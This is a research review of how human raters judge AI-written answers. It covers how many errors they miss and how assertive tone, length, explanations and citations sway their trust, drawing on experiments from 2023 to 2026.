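Many projects include attention checks, which are items designed to catch raters who aren't paying attention. A check might pair a normal response with one that answers an unrelated prompt. A rater could pass it by reading the first sentence of each, so it would catch someone clicking at random but not someone who skips the second half of every response.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that people who pass attention checks can still often accept flawed responses. Only eight of the 188 people who completed the experiment failed the checks. The other 180 each reviewed three AI responses of about 200 words, written to help with everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Two of the three responses broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by proposing an installation in two weeks when the deadline was one. One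 group accepted 39 per cent of these flawed responses unchanged. A second group, whose assistant had asked clarifying questions before answering, accepted 52 per cent.

Some participants noticed the problem and accepted the response anyway, so these figures don't give the exact rate of missed errors. But most of the acceptances probably weren't due to a lack of reading time. Reading 200 words takes about 50 seconds at an average reading speed, and participants spent an average of 81 seconds reviewing each response, or 55 seconds if they had answered questions first. They didn't spend significantly longer on flawed responses than on correct ones.

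None of these measures shows whether a rater verified a claim. A rater whose eyes or cursor rest on "1867" for half a second might be comparing it with what they know or just reading it. Recording which sources people open comes closer. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each paragraph of a response had a button that showed its sources, and participants opened at least one source for 46 per cent of responses, or 37 per cent after clarifying questions. But people can open a source without comparing it with the claim, and someone who already knows the answer doesn't need to open it. The sources in this experiment wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the responses reported them accurately. To find it, participants had to compare the response with the requirements displayed beside it, which they could do without clicking.

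Researchers can also ask raters for evidence of their checking. *In Crowd Veritas* required crowdworkers to give a web address to support each judgment of whether a statement was true. A relevant address shows that the worker found a page on the subject, but they may have misread it or read only the headline.

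## How many errors do raters miss?

Raters miss between about a quarter and about four-fifths of errors, according to the few studies that compare their reports with a better record of the errors in a response. The range is wide partly because the studies use different tasks and different standards for what counts as an error.

A rater who doesn't report the wrong year in the Suez Canal example may not have noticed it, may not have known it was wrong, or may have noticed the error and discounted it. More time might help a rater who skipped the paragraph, and a search engine might help one who didn't know the year, while a rater who discounted the error only needs somewhere to record it.

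### Programmers and wrong answers from ChatGPT

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) provides an early measurement. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. They compared the responses sentence by sentence with the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources, which took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per response. They found errors in 52 per cent of the responses.

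Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then judged answers to eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had got wrong. For each question they rated ChatGPT's response and a human answer without knowing which was which. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, or about four minutes per pair. They could search the web and run code, and every participant tested code from at least one answer. They still failed to identify wrong answers 39 per cent of the time.

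In interviews afterwards, seven participants said that a wrong response had convinced them because it was thorough and easy to read and seemed logical. Six said they lacked the expertise to spot the problem. The researchers found no significant relationship between how well participants knew a topic and how many wrong answers they overlooked. But a study of 12 people could only have detected a large effect, so knowledge may still matter. Participants often overlooked wrong answers when checking them meant running code or reading long documentation, which suggests the effort of checking also played a part.

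Participants preferred ChatGPT's response in 35 per cent of pairs, and 77 per cent of the ChatGPT responses they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT responses were wrong, so someone who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong one about 63 per cent of the time. The difference between 63 and 77 per cent is only about three choices.

### Errors that researchers planted

Researchers who insert errors into a response know where at least some of its errors are. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write two responses to each of 100 prompts, asking for five sentences in most cases and eight in the rest. They changed one to three facts, such as a name, number or date, in one response of each pair and tried to keep the style the same. In one pair, the altered response gives the Leaning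 Tower of Pisa nine storeys and the other gives it eight.

Three raters without special expertise judged which response in each pair was better. On average, they called 18 per cent of pairs a tie and chose the unaltered response in 77 per cent of the rest.

That 77 per cent overstates how often raters found an error, because a rater who finds nothing can still pick the right response by luck. With ties included, raters chose the unaltered response in about 63 per cent of comparisons and the altered one in 19 per cent. If everyone who found a planted error chose the unaltered response, and those who found nothing but still made a choice were right half the time, then lucky correct choices would also make up 19 per cent of comparisons. Subtracting these from the 63 per cent would leave 44 per cent of comparisons in which the rater had found an error.

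This estimate is rough. Some ties may have come from raters who saw the error and thought it trivial, and the unaltered responses may also have contained errors, since the researchers corrected only the obvious ones. If it is even roughly right, raters failed to notice any planted error in about half of the comparisons, even though the texts were short and they could compare two versions side by side.

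Experts also miss many planted errors when the material is harder. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health to verify claims from long AI-written research reports. Each student proposed questions in an area where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident judging. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others, and students had to pass these tests to receive full pay. The students reported high confidence but judged only 60.8 per cent of the test claims correctly.

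That accuracy figure doesn't directly give the share of errors missed, because 120 of the 143 test claims contained a planted error and 23 were true. A student who rejected every claim would have scored 84 per cent. An accuracy of 60.8 per cent means 87 correct judgments. If the students got all 23 true claims right, they caught 64 of the planted errors, and if they got all 23 wrong, they caught 87. They therefore missed between 28 and 47 per cent of the errors.

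The researchers modelled the planted errors on mistakes that real systems make. Some claims cited a paper that didn't exist or didn't support them. Others reversed cause and effect, or stretched a finding beyond the evidence. After the main task, they revealed the test claims to the students, who confirmed the claims' quality.

The students probably missed these errors despite caring about the work and knowing their subject. Checking a difficult claim could take hours, and in a pilot the researchers saw attention fade over long sessions. Detailed knowledge still mattered. In the same pilot, specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on a neighbouring branch.

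In a later stage of the study, the students reviewed AI checkers' verdicts and the reasons for them. When a student had been wrong about a test claim and the checker was right, the student switched to the right answer about 80 per cent of the time. This suggests that the students could recognise most of these errors once they saw the evidence, so some of their original mistakes were probably failures to find it.

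### Errors that a second look turned up

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own, but researchers have to find natural errors before they can study them. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, used several groups of people and an AI model to find them. They collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, including 140 in which they had prompted the chatbot to include an error. Eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers judged the responses, first as a whole and then section by section, where a section is typically a paragraph or list item.

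GPT-5 then checked the same sections. Where the raters disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, the researchers asked general practitioners and trained fact-checkers to decide. They reviewed 834 sections and judged that most contained an error. An individual rater had caught 21 per cent of the sections that the doctors judged to contain errors, and 20 per cent of those that the fact-checkers did.

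The medical professionals caught 11 or 12 per cent of the errors, compared with 22 or 23 per cent for students and 35 to 37 per cent for AI researchers. One likely reason is that the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each response, while the medical professionals could rely on what they already knew. If so, looking things up helped more than medical training did. But the groups rated different sets of sections, so the comparison isn't controlled.

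The overall figure of about 20 per cent probably makes the raters look worse than they were. They were instructed not to spend time verifying references, whereas the doctors were instructed to count an incorrect or non-existent publication as a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that doctors judged wrong had a comment about citations. The doctors and fact-checkers also knew that earlier reviewers had reported problems, so they would have been more suspicious than someone reading the response for the first time.

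Other features of the design lower the estimate. If every rater and GPT-5 overlooked the same error, the section containing it usually never reached the doctors, so the error isn't counted as missed. Many of the errors that did reach them were serious. In 35 per cent of their judgments, made before they read the earlier reviewers' comments, doctors found incorrect information that would hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

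Cecil and Freedman repeated the procedure on part of MedExpert, an existing dataset in which experts had marked errors in chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the experts had left unmarked, and doctors confirmed errors in 51 of them. Some of these errors concerned details such as the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, which the original experts may have ignored because their task focused on clinical harm. Others could have caused harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

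Recognising medical errors often takes outside knowledge, but people also miss errors that don't require it. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) examines statements that don't match a given source text, and reports that existing human annotations often left out errors. The researchers had a language model suggest further candidates and reviewed these themselves, which raised the total from 1,627 to 2,131. The original annotations had therefore covered at most 76 per cent of the errors. Since the source text contained everything needed to recognise a mismatch, failure to notice is a more plausible explanation than lack of knowledge.

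### Noticing an error and discounting it

In a 2023 experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in texts and a separate group scored the texts' overall quality. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did. The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from the original datasets. Six of the ten kinds of error had a measurable effect on the scores, and the other four appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of texts.

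Unreliable error labels could make factual errors appear to have a weak effect even if people care about facts. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, so more of the factual labels were probably wrong. Suppose that 30 per cent of texts contain a factual error, and that quality raters always spot it and take off a full point. Suppose also that the crowdworkers who label errors catch only half of them and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the texts without errors. The flagged texts would then score only 0.63 points lower on average than the rest, so factual errors would seem to matter less than they do.

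Gross inattention is an unlikely explanation. As a check, the researchers sometimes paired a response with one written for a different prompt, and more than 97 per cent of the time, crowdworkers rated the mismatched response lower. But someone who skimmed could also pass this check.

Raters can be much less attentive on longer tasks. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a project that spent almost £800 on crowdworkers to evaluate summaries of long inputs. The researchers screened participants, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and visible, but only 24 per cent of the crowdworkers passed it.

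In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers also marked the mismatched responses as containing more factual errors, although these came from the same models and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form an early impression of a response and let it influence their other judgments. Such a rater can report an error without having found one, or overlook a real error in a response that makes a good first impression.

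Even crowdworkers who were looking for factual errors reported too few of them, especially in confident-sounding responses, so at least part of the problem was that they didn't notice or recognise the errors.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied the same question using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people ask two models a question and pick the better response. They had GPT-4-Turbo score the responses in about 5,200 comparisons on 29 properties, including the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. From these scores they estimated how likely a response was to win if it was better than the other response on one property and equal on the rest.

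When people judged a pair of responses, the one with fewer severe errors had a 63 per cent chance of winning. The chance was 52 per cent for moderate errors and 49 per cent for minor ones, so minor errors made essentially no difference to the vote. GPT-4-Turbo, which judged the same pairs, was more sensitive, at 76 per cent for severe errors, 58 per cent for moderate and 50 per cent for minor ones.

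This comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo because the same model decided which responses contained errors. It could take into account the same errors when choosing a response that it could detect when scoring one. Four of the researchers checked its error labels and agreed with 85 per cent of them, so the labels are useful, but the model still has that advantage. The broader claim that advanced models are more sensitive to errors than people also depends heavily on this one model. Among the other 31 models in the study, the highest figure for severe errors was 65 per cent, barely above the human figure.

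Unlike paid raters, voters on Chatbot Arena didn't have to check anything, and many presumably asked questions because they didn't know the answers. A vote for a response containing an error could therefore mean that the voter didn't notice the error, couldn't recognise it or didn't mind it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by planting an error in one of two responses, having a rater choose between them, and then asking which errors the rater found. A rater who names the planted error but still prefers that response gave the error little weight. If the rater doesn't name it, the researchers could point to the sentence and ask whether it is true. A rater who now sees the mistake had overlooked it, while one who still can't tell lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

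Cecil and Freedman partly addressed this question by collecting overall and section-by-section accuracy judgments from the same raters. Overall ratings correlated only loosely with the share of sections with errors (−0.39). Most responses with at least three sections and a perfect average accuracy rating contained at least one section with an error. Raters discounting errors they had noticed can't fully explain this, because the instructions said that a single incorrect statement could make a response inaccurate. Raters also gave the overall rating before they judged each section, so they may not yet have noticed the errors.

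### Who decides what counts as an error

Unless researchers planted the errors, an error counts as missed only when someone else thinks the rater should have reported it, and the people who make that judgement often disagree. When two doctors reviewed the same disputed section for Cecil and Freedman, they agreed on whether it contained an error 81 per cent of the time, so for about one section in five, whether the original rater had missed an error depended on which doctor reviewed it. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67 per cent of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was close to zero in both groups, partly because reviewers marked most of the sections as wrong. Agreement might be higher on an ordinary sample of sections.

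Raters also report errors that aren't there, so the number of errors they report is a poor guide to how many they catch. A rater who flags two correct sentences and misses two false ones will report the right number of errors without having found any. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test highlighted the words that contained an error and chose a category for it. The researchers reviewed 108 of these annotations and judged 45 per cent to be correct. Some of the rest may have marked a real problem under the wrong category.

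An automatic checker can also serve as the standard. In 2024, Wei and colleagues published one called SAFE, which splits a response into single claims and searches Google for evidence on each. They compared its labels with crowdworkers' labels and re-examined claims on which the two disagreed. According to Findeis and colleagues, the checker sometimes outperformed non-expert raters. But re-examining disputed claims only shows which side was right more often on those claims, and can't reveal false claims that both accepted. The result also depends on who re-examines the claims, which is a particular concern if they built the checker.

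SAFE also does much worse on specialised material. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested a GPT-4.1 version on claims from research reports, using labels that experts had reviewed over several rounds. It judged 56 per cent of the claims correctly and recognised only 41 per cent of those that the evidence supported. Anyone who used it to grade raters on such reports would penalise them for accepting many true claims.

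## Which surface features do raters take as signs of correctness?

A rater who hasn't checked a claim still has to give a judgment, and may infer quality from surface cues, which are features visible without checking, such as length, a confident tone or a list of sources. Several programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues cited such cues as reasons for accepting wrong answers.

People can be mistaken about what convinced them, and correlations can mislead too. If raters prefer responses with more citations, the citations may have persuaded them, or better models may cite more. An experiment avoids both problems by changing one feature and keeping the rest of the answer the same. Researchers have run roughly this kind of experiment on tone, length, explanations and citations. Most of these experiments asked people how much they trusted one answer rather than asking them to choose between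 two.

### Assertive tone and complex language

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts they gave five models. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic. Two more were to use simple language, as if for a child, or complex language with technical terms. Including responses written without these instructions, the models produced 1,500 outputs.

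As in the first experiment, separate groups of crowdworkers scored quality and marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex the language was. Their ratings confirmed that the instructions worked, although simply worded responses also came across as less assertive.

The instructions could have changed how many errors the responses really contained, so the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding those in which the model refused to answer.

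| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simpler language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| More complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors in every condition, and tone misled them. They marked errors more often in cautious responses than in assertive ones, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers marked about one assertive response as wrong for every 11 that the researchers did.

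Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, they probably did little of this. They received 60p for each pair of responses and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes reading each pair and looking for seven kinds of error.

Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. That would explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more. The crowdworkers' total for cautious responses was also closer to the researchers' total, but a few false alarms could have caused this, rather than better checking. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" might mark a response as wrong without having found a mistake.

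The annotations the paper calls "expert" are the other weak point, because they came from researchers who had designed the experiment and knew what they expected to find. The 300 examples were also split across five conditions, with only about 60 in each, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent amounts to fewer than ten responses. The finding that crowdworkers miss many errors is therefore more certain than the exact effect of tone.

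Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because the crowdworkers also missed repetition, which they could have noticed without looking anything up. The researchers found repetition in 10.5 per cent of the assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found it in 1.2 per cent. When there was no instruction, the figures were 5.1 and 3.2 per cent respectively.

Complex language had less effect on judgments of fact. Crowdworkers reported factual errors about equally often in simple and complex responses. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones, so complex language was weak evidence of correctness.

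Across the outputs, overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These figures don't show how much tone raises a score, because good responses may also sound more assertive. When the researchers deliberately changed the tone, instructions to sound assertive raised quality scores only slightly, while instructions to sound cautious produced the lowest scores, so raters seem to penalise a cautious tone more than they reward an assertive one.

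### Length

Hidden instructions about tone can change what a response says as well as its tone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in a journal). They first recorded a model's answer to each question, then had the model write explanations of different lengths for that answer, so length couldn't affect whether the answer was right.

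Of the 301 people in the study, 179 took part in the experiment on length. Each saw 40 answers to exam-style or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The shortest versions, about nine words long, contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Short explanations added a reason and had a median length of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words. The opening phrase expressed low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers varied it independently of the model's actual confidence.

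People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers. The reported Bayes factors were 25 for the first comparison and over 100 for the second, meaning the data were that many times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, so they don't show how much the extra words raised confidence.

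Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, and guessing would give 0.5. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did.

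The task was hard for participants because the researchers chose questions so that the models were wrong 37 to 50 per cent of the time, most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and the instructions for the trivia questions forbade looking anything up. A rater with a search engine could benefit more from a long explanation, because it contains more claims to check. Even the long explanations were short compared with the responses many raters read, so the experiment can't show whether confidence keeps rising at 600 words.

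For longer texts, the evidence comes from votes. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on pairs of responses from models that search the web. Users voted in the same way as on Chatbot Arena. To estimate how a feature relates to the votes, the researchers extended the formula that reward models use:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + βd))

Here s is the general strength of the model that wrote each response, d is how much more of the feature response A has than response B, on a standard scale, and β is estimated from the votes. If β is positive, responses with more of the feature win more often than expected from their models' strength. Leaderboards can adjust for style with the same method by ranking models on s alone.

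Longer responses tended to win (β = 0.334), but the effect was smaller when users wanted a simple fact (β = 0.156). Someone who asks for an analysis may have good reason to want a longer answer, so the votes don't show that people took length as a sign of accuracy. Adjusting a leaderboard for length doesn't resolve this, because it removes credit for covering more of the subject along with credit for padding. It also doesn't identify false claims.

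Specialists may care less about length. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. After adjusting for citations, content and which models wrote the answers, they found a slightly negative but not statistically significant association between length and preference.

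In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until the responses became repetitive. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in both short and long responses than in those of medium length, which suggests they did not simply treat length as proof of accuracy. But crowdworkers in the experiment on tone missed most of the errors, so these reports are a poor guide to where the errors were.

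### Explanations

Models usually add supporting details to their answers, which could help a rater judge the answer or just make it more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, using an experiment with 308 people. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data.

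Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered half of the questions correctly and half incorrectly. Its answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often their final answers were correct.

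| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Without sources, an explanation led people to follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy by 11 points when it was right and lowered it by almost five when it was wrong. People also rated the justification for its answers almost identically, at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, a clear sign that they weren't judging the explanations by whether they were true.

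Explanations also made people less curious. Among participants who saw a wrong answer, 65 per cent wanted to ask a follow-up question when it came without an explanation, compared with only 28 per cent when it came with one. An explanation added a paragraph to a one-sentence answer, but it didn't significantly change how long people spent on the question.

The explained answers were much longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of length. Work by Steyvers and colleagues helps somewhat, because their short and long versions both gave reasons and people still trusted the long ones more.

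Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained evidence against those answers. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil put more than two-thirds of South Americans there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People were right 30.3 per cent of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7 per cent when it was consistent.

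The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the questions that happened to have them may also have been easier. Still, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself. Most people missed or ignored the contradiction. About 70 per cent gave the same wrong answer as Theta, although every explanation was under 180 words and the researchers expected most people to be able to spot the problem.

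Raters often compare two responses side by side, which may change how they react to explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined being news reporters and judged headlines that a model suggested. The type of explanation made no significant difference to their trust when they rated the suggestions one at a time. But when they ranked several together, they trusted suggestions with a justification more than those with only a claim that the model had thought carefully.

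In the rankings, people also put deliberately false justifications below genuine ones, so comparing responses seems to have helped them notice a difference. But a headline isn't true or false the way a date is, and the researchers didn't measure whether people's trust led them to better choices. Comparing two responses might make raters more sensitive to weak reasoning, more easily impressed by a response that includes a justification, or both.

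### Sources and citations

In the experiment with Theta, sources, unlike explanations, raised accuracy whether Theta was right or wrong. When Theta was wrong, people did best with sources and no explanation, at 31.8 per cent accuracy. Adding an explanation cut this to 23.1 per cent, removing most of the benefit of the sources.

Kim and colleagues found that these sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so anyone who opened one had a fair chance of finding the answer. Each of the 308 participants had four chances to open a source, but 189 never did. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who opened none. More careful people may also be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not account for all of that difference.

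Even when an answer was wrong and unexplained, adding links to sources raised the average rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. It also raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43. Some presumably became more confident because they read a source and rejected Theta's answer, but fewer than three in ten opened one.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger randomised experiment, with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read Google AI search responses to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines, gun control and inflation. Some saw the responses with reference links, and others saw the same text without them. They rated each response on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a measure of trust.

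References raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect that the researchers could measure fairly precisely because the sample was large. In some responses, they replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust was 0.02 points lower for these responses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with references spent about six seconds longer on each question, hardly enough time to open a page and compare it with the text.

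The other links in each altered response still worked, so the result doesn't show that people would accept a response in which every reference was false. But one of Google's original responses came close to testing this. The question was about government policy to fight inflation, but the response recommended cutting taxes and increasing public spending, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. References significantly increased trust in that response too.

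Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw only citations to pages that the system had found for other people's questions.

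Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust almost as much as five. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Trust was therefore about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none.

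According to the paper's abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers random citations that participants had checked, and it found no significant difference in trust. The main analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

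Much of the drop in trust when citations were random probably came from chance differences between the two groups of people or the questions they asked, rather than from people noticing that the citations were random. A citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for only about 10 per cent of the answers that had citations. In the rest, random and relevant citations should have looked the same. For the checked answers alone to produce the average drop of 0.27 points, trust in them would have had to fall by almost three points, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55.

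Votes on real searches are consistent with the idea that people respond to citations without checking them. Miroyan and colleagues found that responses with more citations won more often (β = 0.209). For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. The association with winning was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (β = 0.273) as for supporting ones (β = 0.285). This suggests that voters didn't penalise irrelevant citations much, but it doesn't prove that those citations caused the wins, since the responses may have appealed to voters for other reasons.

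Scientists seem to be more discerning. Hou and colleagues found that researchers preferred responses that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the range of sources went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. Both effects had the same direction in a separate set of 169 comparisons by 31 annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them. Those annotators also tended to reject responses whose citations didn't match the reference list at the end, which a reader can spot without opening the sources.

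The scientists and the Search Arena voters may disagree less than they appear to. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of the number of citations while holding the range of sources fixed, so the extra citations in their analysis are largely repeated references to the same few papers, which a reader can reasonably find annoying. A Search Arena voter who prefers seven websites to three is responding to something closer to the range of sources.

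### Headings, lists and exact figures

None of the experiments above isolates the effect of headings or bulleted lists. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT for single-paragraph answers because its original answers to their questions ran from 48 to 213 words and varied in their use of paragraphs and lists. Their results therefore apply to plain prose. A direct test would give two groups the same text with the same planted error, add headings and bullets for one group, and count how many people in each found the error.

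Formatting could make raters either more or less likely to catch errors. Headings might make a response look organised and well researched, but they could also help a rater with three minutes find the section most likely to contain a mistake. A preference for formatted responses wouldn't show that raters take formatting as a sign of correctness, because they may simply find those responses easier to use.

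Detail is just as hard to separate from substance. Hou and colleagues measured how much of each response's content was missing from its rival, and found that a typical increase in this unique content went with a 4.2-point higher chance of winning. This was the largest association they measured for researchers' preferences in the main dataset. Unique content might be padding, or it might be a relevant finding that the other response left out, which a rater should reward.

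An exact figure can make a sentence sound researched. "The canal opened in 1867" sounds more knowledgeable than "the canal opened in the 1860s", though only the second sentence is true. But an exact figure is also easier to check. Readers could reject Theta's answer about Brazil using only the populations it gave, and a vaguer explanation would have hidden the mistake. An experiment on detail would have to record both how much people trust the precise version and how often they catch it when it is wrong.

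### When it makes sense to use a cue

Raters who rely on surface cues aren't necessarily being careless. They can't check everything, and a cue that is more common in right responses than in wrong ones carries real information. Suppose a rater compares a right response with a wrong one and picks whichever sounds more confident, guessing if they sound the same. If a is the share of right responses that sound confident and b is the share of wrong ones that do, the chance of picking the right response is:

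1/2 + (a − b)/2

If 70 per cent of right responses and 30 per cent of wrong ones sound confident, a rater who compares one of each and picks the one that sounds more confident will be right 70 per cent of the time without checking anything. A rater who finds the error in a quarter of the pairs would be right 77.5 per cent of the time if they used confidence to decide the rest, and 62.5 per cent if they guessed.

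Several results support this defence. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared with low-confidence answers. This finding comes from a later analysis of only the ratings where wording and confidence happened to match, not from a new experiment. But it suggests that people interpret hedges sensibly when the hedges reflect the model's confidence.

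Deferring to the model was also often the best option. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered after seeing the model's answer. On questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

The results from Kim and colleagues can be read the same way. Theta was right only half the time, which is a harsh test. Going by the accuracy figures in the table, an explanation alone improves people's overall accuracy when the system is right more than about 30 per cent of the time. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would answer about 72 per cent of questions correctly with an explanation and 63 per cent without. Sources alone lead to higher accuracy than an explanation alone when the system is right less than about 75 per cent of the time.

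That is a good argument for someone who wants an answer, but a weaker one for a rater, whose job includes finding the model's errors. An explanation can make people right more often overall and still make them miss more errors, as it did when Theta was wrong.

The value of a cue also depends on where the responses come from. If every response sounds confident, a and b are equal and the cue is no better than guessing. If wrong responses sound confident more often than right ones, the cue is worse than guessing. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of a response with a single hidden sentence, and their own checks found no improvement in accuracy when the tone was more confident. A person who writes a detailed, well-referenced answer has usually had to learn something about the subject. A model can produce an answer that looks the same with almost no extra computation.

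Developers also gain little from a rater who follows these cues. A program can count words, headings and citations far more easily than a person can, so a rating that mostly reflects them adds little information. Raters are more useful for identifying false claims, which a program can't easily do, but a cue that applies to a whole response doesn't help them find those claims.

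## Do agreement and accuracy fall as responses get longer?

The evidence doesn't clearly show that accuracy and agreement fall as responses get longer, although a longer response gives a rater more places to miss an error. In the few experiments that measured accuracy at different lengths, listeners were less accurate with longer texts, but length had no consistent effect on readers. All the texts in those experiments were short. Several studies found lower agreement on longer texts, but others didn't, and long texts usually differ from short ones in other ways that could explain a drop.

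### Accuracy

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people, mostly professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare, 15 reasoning problems adapted from a well-known test of critical thinking. Each problem came with an answer written by GPT-5, with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers had made seven of the answers wrong by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning.

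The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers later sorted them into thirds by length. The table shows their estimates of how often participants judged an answer correctly, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

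Participants caught the fewest errors in the short answers, where they should have caught the most if longer answers hid errors better. The researchers had predicted that people would do best with medium-length answers, which counts in favour of the result, but the intervals are wide. If the estimates are independent, the medium result differs from the short one by about 2.3 standard errors and from the long one by about 1.8. The usual threshold for treating a difference as more than chance is about 2.

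The bigger weakness is that each problem had only one answer, so answers of different lengths were also answers to different problems. The seven wrong answers were split into three length groups, with two or three per group on average, so a single obvious mistake could have produced the peak in the middle group. The statistical model accounted for some problems being harder than others, but with so few problems it can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. It also didn't account for differences between participants, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than it estimated.

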